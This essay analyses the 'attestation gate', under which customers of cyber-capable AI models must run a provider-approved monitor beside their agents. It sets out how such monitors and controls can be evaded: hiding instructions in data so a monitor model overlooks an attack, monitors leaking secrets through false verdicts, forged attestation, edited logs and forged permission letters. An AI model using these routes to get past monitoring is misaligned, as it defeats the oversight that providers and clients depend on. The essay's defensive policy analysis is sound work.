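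The firm could accept the first kind of change without a full review, because the unchanged output program would still limit what a faulty or dishonest repair could send.

#### Competing products

EFF's *WEI?* warned that Google's browser proposal would make it harder for new browsers to enter the market, because websites might accept only browsers they already knew. Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* argued that such checks lead to a closed web. A small company with a better monitor would face the same barrier if a large provider accepted only its own monitor.

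If a customer used two providers and each required all model calls to pass through its own monitor, each monitor might record the customer's conversations with the other provider's model. The customer could run a separate virtual machine for each provider, but then neither monitor would cover all of a job that used both models. The providers could reduce both problems by accepting each other's monitors, and a common record format such as TRACE would help them compare the results.

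#### Open or secret code

Jin and colleagues warn that people can study an open guardrail to get around it, and this applies to any published monitor. In Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring, either party can practise on an identical copy of the open model for as long as it likes, and could then hide instructions in its data that reliably make the model overlook an attack.

*Auditor in a box* suggests approving several models and choosing one at random for each run. An attack would then have to defeat all of them at once to be certain of success, a qualification the post omits. With three models, an attack that works on only one has a one-in-three chance on each run, and the post relies on the consequences of being caught to deter such attempts.

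A closed model would be harder to practice against, but a reader of *Auditor in a box* pointed out that it could leak secrets through its verdicts, for example by making a false accusation whenever it found that a company used a particular technique. The reader proposed that five models from auditors in five countries decide by majority vote, so that three would have to collude.

Cryptography offers a more extreme form of secrecy. *Monitoring in the Dark* (2025) develops a method in which both sides learn whether a system broke a rule, but the monitoring side learns nothing else about the system's behaviour and the monitored side never learns the rule. The method suits rules that can be written as exact formulas over signals, such as those from drones. A formula that recognises a malicious script would be hard to write. Customers also could not object to the scope of a rule they could not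 see.

The case for publication is stronger for some parts of the monitor than for others. Knowing a classifier's weights helps someone find wording that it will miss, whereas knowing that the monitor blocks every system outside the client's list does not help the firm reach one. The provider could therefore publish the rules, the output program and the code that runs the classifier, and keep only the weights secret. The firm would then know the most that a flag could reveal, though not exactly what triggered it.

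### Proving approval without identifying the machine

An attestation report can normally be traced to one processor, so someone who collected the firm's reports could count its machines, see when they were in use, and perhaps recognise the same machine on jobs for different clients.

An intermediary between the machine and the service can hide the processor's identity from the service. For Trusted Platform Modules, a "privacy certificate authority" checks a chip's permanent key and then certifies a temporary one. The chip can use a different temporary key for each service, so the services cannot link the keys to each other. In *A short introduction to TPMs*, mjg59 notes that the authority is an attractive target because anyone who broke into it could fake attestations and learn which machines used which services. For an access gate, an outside verifier could act as the intermediary and leave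 the processor's identity out of its tokens.

Direct anonymous attestation removes the need for an intermediary in every exchange. A chip first proves to an issuer that it is genuine and receives a credential for a secret number, f, which the issuer does not learn. Later, the chip uses a zero-knowledge proof to show a verifier that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It can also send a pseudonym:

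N = B^f

The calculation uses a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work out f from N. If the verifier always uses the same base, B, a chip always produces the same N, so the verifier can recognise a returning chip without knowing which chip it is. If B is random each time, the verifier cannot link two visits by the same chip. When someone extracts and publishes a chip's secret, f, verifiers can calculate B^f themselves and reject that chip.

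The first such scheme was insecure and had to be corrected. Later versions were included in the TPM 2.0 standard and an Intel product. However, AMD's and Intel's attestation reports for confidential virtual machines rely on certificates for individual processors, so a provider that wanted anonymous evidence from them would need an intermediary or new hardware support.

Some of the gate's defences work without identifying the processor. If the provider used one base for a whole month, it could count the credentials that each pseudonym requested and notice a stolen key in heavy use. If the issuer enrolled only processors in well-guarded data centres, a valid credential would also show that the machine was in one.

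The provider may still want to identify the chip. It already knows the firm from its account, so hiding the chip protects the pattern of the firm's work but not its name. After an intrusion, investigators would want to find the machine, preserve its logs and check whether anyone had opened it. A provider might also suspect a chip whose secret nobody had published, and it could not look up that chip by its pseudonym. For a model that can write working exploits, these reasons will probably outweigh the customer's interest in hiding its machines from the provider. The case for anonymity is stronger when the firm shows its proof to outsiders. For example, a client may want to know that the agent on its network is running under an approved monitor, but it doesn't need to know which machine the agent is on.

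## How the gate compares with other ways of overseeing customers

The gate burdens the security firm, which has to run software the provider chose, wait for approval before patching it, and stop work when the verifier fails. These demands are reasonable only if the provider's other methods would miss something important. Providers already watch their own servers, vet customers and write contracts. They can also audit customers' records or run the agents themselves.

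### What OpenAI and Anthropic require now

OpenAI divides Daybreak into two tiers. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, under which some models refuse fewer requests for defensive work such as malware analysis. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations and covers authorised security tests and vulnerability research. One of the Red models, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, can find unknown vulnerabilities and develop chains of exploits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

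An organisation that wants the more restricted GPT‑6 Cyber must meet further conditions. OpenAI can check some of them automatically, but others depend on a review or a promise.

| Condition for GPT‑6 Cyber | How OpenAI can check it |
|---|---|
| The organisation is genuine and has a suitable purpose | A review of its application |
| Requests come from an approved project with Daybreak Red switched on | Automatically, from the API key and settings |
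| Requests come from listed network addresses | Automatically, from the connection |
| Projects with zero data retention use Private Safety Processing | Apparently automatically, since requests can fail without it |
| Only the organisation's own staff use the model, on systems they have permission to test | The organisation's promise |

OpenAI also verifies a "required security setup", but its help page does not explain what that includes.

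Earlier in 2026, OpenAI announced that individuals using its most permissive cyber models would have to turn on stronger account security from June. Organisations could instead "attest" that their staff sign in by a method that resists phishing. Here, "attest" means that the customer declares this without providing hardware evidence.

Anthropic restricts its Mythos models in a similar way. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that only vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences can use Mythos 5.1, while anyone can buy Fable 5.1. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the June terms for the previous versions also let Anthropic keep all traffic for 30 days, even from customers with zero-retention agreements.

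Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep that data in their own cloud accounts, but The Stack points out that Anthropic's systems must still be able to monitor it. This is a condition on the customer's environment, and Anthropic can presumably tell when its software cannot read the stored data. But the condition concerns stored conversations, and none of the conditions either company has announced appears to test what software runs beside the agent.

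### What the gate would add to each alternative

| Method | What the provider sees | What the customer must accept | Main costs | Whom it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring at the provider's servers | Prompts, responses and the account | Automated reading of its text | Classifiers and storage | People whose text reveals the misuse |
| Identity checks and contracts | Who the customer is and what it promises | A review and limits on use | Staff time and delay | Strangers, and firms with a reputation to lose |
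| Audits after the fact | The records the customer kept | Outsiders reading its files | Auditors' time | Firms that fear an audit and cannot rewrite their records |
| Agent environments hosted by the provider | Activity on the hosted machine | Client data and passwords on that machine | Computing, and links into clients' networks | People who need the agent to act from there |
| Attestation gate | What the monitor reports | The provider's software on its own machine | A confidential virtual machine, approvals and outages | People who cannot forge the evidence or work elsewhere |

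Customers of a hosted model cannot avoid monitoring that runs on the provider's servers. In June, Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 could block a cyber, biology or chemistry query and send it to an older model instead. Anthropic said this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions.

Monitoring across sessions also puts little burden on the customer. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Anthropic charges nothing for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, though customers pay their cloud company for storage and traffic. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and its staff cannot read the flagged text unless the customer shares it.

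The gate would add a record of what the agent's scripts did on the machine and which other models it used. This record is useful for an agent with a command line but not for a chatbot.

The provider may also come to see less on its own servers. If Private Inference hides prompts from OpenAI, any check for misuse has to run inside "attested confidential environments" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*).

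Identity checks are cheap and give the provider someone to hold responsible. The gate would add evidence that the customer is running the monitor as promised.

An audit is only as reliable as the customer's records. When OpenAI's system raises an alert, the customer investigates and decides what to share, so a dishonest firm could send an edited log. An attested monitor that chains its log entries together would expose the edit. The provider could require such a log without making access depend on continual renewals. The firm would then avoid the outages that renewals can cause, but the provider would be slower to notice an attack.

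The closest substitute for the gate is for the provider to host the agent. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and go through a separate check before they act. These are general-purpose assistants, but a provider could offer security firms a similar arrangement. The provider would not need attestation to know what software the machine was running, and the customer could not open the machine to steal its keys.

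For a provider that cares only about control, hosting is therefore better than the gate. But hosting is a problem for the security firm, because its clients' passwords and security weaknesses would be stored on the provider's computer. Attestation could reduce that worry if the provider ran the agent in a confidential virtual machine and proved to the firm that the provider's staff could not look inside. Clients that don't let their data leave the building would still refuse. The commercial case for the gate is strongest with these clients, even though hardware on their own premises provides weaker evidence.

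### Three customers

Suppose a careless firm sets its agent to test a client's network, and the agent follows a connection to a supplier's server that nobody authorised it to touch. The provider's servers receive the command but not the client's list of authorised systems, so they would probably let it through. A monitor with that list would block the connection, while an audit might find the mistake weeks later.

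This firm doesn't want to cheat, however, so it could get the same protection by installing a monitor such as OpenShell voluntarily. The gate still helps if an engineer switches the monitor off to fix a fault and forgets to switch it back on. If the monitor holds the key that signs requests to the model, the agent can't use the model until the monitor is running again. For careless customers, a provider might achieve most of the gate's benefit by supplying a good monitor with sensible default settings.

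The second firm is dishonest. It is a registered company with real clients, but it also breaks into businesses that never agreed to a test. It rents its machines from an independent cloud company. It would pass an identity check and sign any contract. Its prompts look like those for an authorised test, and it can edit its records before an audit.

The gate makes the most difference to this firm. Its staff cannot reach the processor to extract a key, and if they turn the monitor off, they lose access to the model. The firm could still invent a client by giving the monitor a forged permission letter for a victim's network, so the provider would have to confirm consent with the network's owner. The firm could also move an exploit to another computer or do the work with another company's model. Hosting the agent would stop the same attacks and could be evaded in the same ways.

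The third customer is a state that owns its hardware. If the provider ships gated weights to the state's facility, the state can forge the attestation, obtain the decryption key and run the model without the monitor. Contracts and audits would not help much, and the provider could not see the requests because they would no longer pass through its servers.

Against a state, the provider's decision about where to keep the model matters far more than the gate. If the model stays on the provider's servers, the provider can still read the text and close the account. A report from the state's own machine, however, proves little about how the agent behaves. The provider could accept reports only from named cloud sites. A front company for the state would then face the same obstacles as the dishonest firm, though it would have more skilled staff and perhaps some influence over the cloud company.

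### Ansari's taxonomy

In *Beyond Training*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use. Ansari based the ratings on academic papers and on product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and surveyed Amazon's Bedrock in less depth. The copies of the documentation date from May 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic announced their systems for monitoring data that customers store. When the evidence supported either of two ratings, Ansari chose the more cautious one.

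| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling | 2 |
| Requires R&D | Important parts are missing, and need roughly five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | Nobody has a production version | 1 |

The fifteen include account identity checks, licensing, output filtering and tool sandboxing, so most alternatives to the gate are already on sale. The rating does not mean they can withstand a determined opponent. Ansari rates TEE attestation as near-term and attributes the delay to providers' product decisions rather than missing technology.

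Ansari's version of attestation covers the machine that runs the model. A gate for a hosted model instead covers the customer's machine, which runs only the agent, so the rating applies most directly to gated weights, where the customer becomes what the taxonomy calls a deployer.

#### The adversary matrix

Ansari also rates every mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, user and fine-tuner (someone who retrains the model). These are the ratings of seven mechanisms against deployers.

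| Mechanism | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account identity and tracing | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| Licensing and access control | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| Output filtering | Adequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Tool sandboxing | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| Rate limits | Adequate | Partial | Partial |
| TEE attestation | Partial | Adequate | Partial |
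| Cryptographic signing of tool calls | Adequate | Adequate | Partial |

Seventeen of the twenty methods are inadequate against a highly capable deployer such as a state, and the last three in the table offer only partial protection. Most of the seventeen fail because they depend on a provider's platform, which a state can avoid by running the model itself.

Even the partial ratings may be too high for a state that has the weights. Ansari lowers attestation's rating because a state might compromise the manufacturer's keys or attestation service, but a state that has the server could more easily extract its attestation key. Rate limits keep a partial rating because Ansari assumes the state still needs the provider's platform to operate at commercial scale, but a state using the model for espionage may not.

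The table also shows attestation working better against a medium-capability deployer than a low-capability one, which is hard to explain. The general decline in effectiveness as adversaries become more capable is more convincing than any single cell.

#### The reliability check

A second person independently rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

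κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is 5/7, or 0.714, and the published result implies a chance agreement of about 0.388:

κ = (0.714 − 0.388) / (1 − 0.388) ≈ 0.53

Ansari's main figure is 0.74, from a version of kappa that penalises disagreements by the square of their size. Both disagreements were of one point on a four-point scale, so each received a ninth of the penalty for a three-point disagreement.

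The weighted version suits an ordered scale, but seven mechanisms are too few for either figure to be precise. The second rater was more cautious in both disagreements, and adopting those ratings would reduce the number of deployable mechanisms from fifteen to thirteen. One of the two disputed mechanisms was the signing of tool calls, which is among the strongest in the matrix. The check covered only readiness, so it does not show how reliable the adversary ratings are.

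### Who would accept the gate

The best incentive a provider can offer customers to run a monitor is probably a more capable model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across frontier models. A firm that sells security tests already accepts vetting and an address list in return for fewer refusals, and it might accept a monitor to get a model it couldn't otherwise use.

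The dispute over Anthropic's data retention suggests that confidentiality is a weaker incentive. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes customers' objections to the 30-day retention rule. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing as a way to avoid such a rule. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready.

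More than 100 customers had worked with Anthropic on the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. This suggests that many businesses will tolerate automated monitoring if they keep the data. But these businesses can now keep their data while being monitored, without installing a monitor or giving up control of a machine. The gate offers extra confidentiality mainly to customers who need the model on their own premises.

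Lower liability could also attract customers. An attested log might help the security firm show a client, an insurer or a court that its agent did not cause an intrusion. A provider could accept part of the liability for customers who run its monitor. OpenAI's Daybreak rules instead make customers responsible for staying within their approved use.

If two providers sold equally good cyber models and only one required the gate, most firms would choose the one without it. Honest firms would avoid the approvals and outages that come with the gate, and dishonest firms would also avoid the monitor. The provider with the gate would lose both honest customers and the ones it most wanted to watch.

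A provider acting alone could probably impose the gate only on a model clearly better than anything its rivals would sell to the same customer. Otherwise, the leading providers would need a common requirement, set by an agreement or a law. Consistent with this, Ansari rates TEE attestation as "structurally blocked" under industry self-regulation, but as a primary lever in agreements between states.

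A shared monitor would make a common requirement easier to adopt. NVIDIA's agent-safety platform is one candidate. Its partners include Anthropic and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Google, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*.

### Models that anyone can download

The gate works because the provider can refuse a request or withhold a key. A developer that publishes its model's weights in readable form gives up both powers. A customer can then run the model without a monitor and retrain it to remove its refusals. The gate therefore restrains a dishonest firm only while the gated model is clearly better than the best model the firm can download.

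Ansari concludes that models running on private machines with no network supervisor have to be governed through the chips. OpenAI has suggested giving each GPU a cryptographic identity, so that only authorised parties' GPUs could decrypt a model's weights. This would strengthen control over gated weights and make theft harder, but it cannot affect weights already public.

A more ambitious proposal would design GPUs to load only models with a safety certificate, much as browsers warn users about websites without valid certificates. The rule might apply only to models above some level of danger. Nobody can yet certify reliably that a model is safe, so the certificate might instead confirm that the weights are the developer's originals. That would block versions retrained for crime, but also harmless ones that researchers and businesses had adapted for their own work.

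The check would also be hard to enforce. A GPU receives blocks of numbers and instructions for multiplying them, and it cannot easily detect whether they belong to a certified model. If the check were in NVIDIA's driver, which runs on the owner's computer, the owner could try to alter the driver or disguise the model as other data. A stronger version would put the check in the GPU's firmware and allow only approved software to run. That would give the chip maker much the same control over owners that critics of trusted computing feared.

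Even then, a certificate for the weights would not show that anyone was monitoring the agent. The chip would also have to require evidence of an approved monitor and stop running the model without it. NVIDIA would have little commercial reason to sell such a chip if buyers could get unrestricted ones from a competitor. Existing GPUs would lack the check, and a rule limited to data-centre GPUs would miss any smaller models that can run on other hardware.
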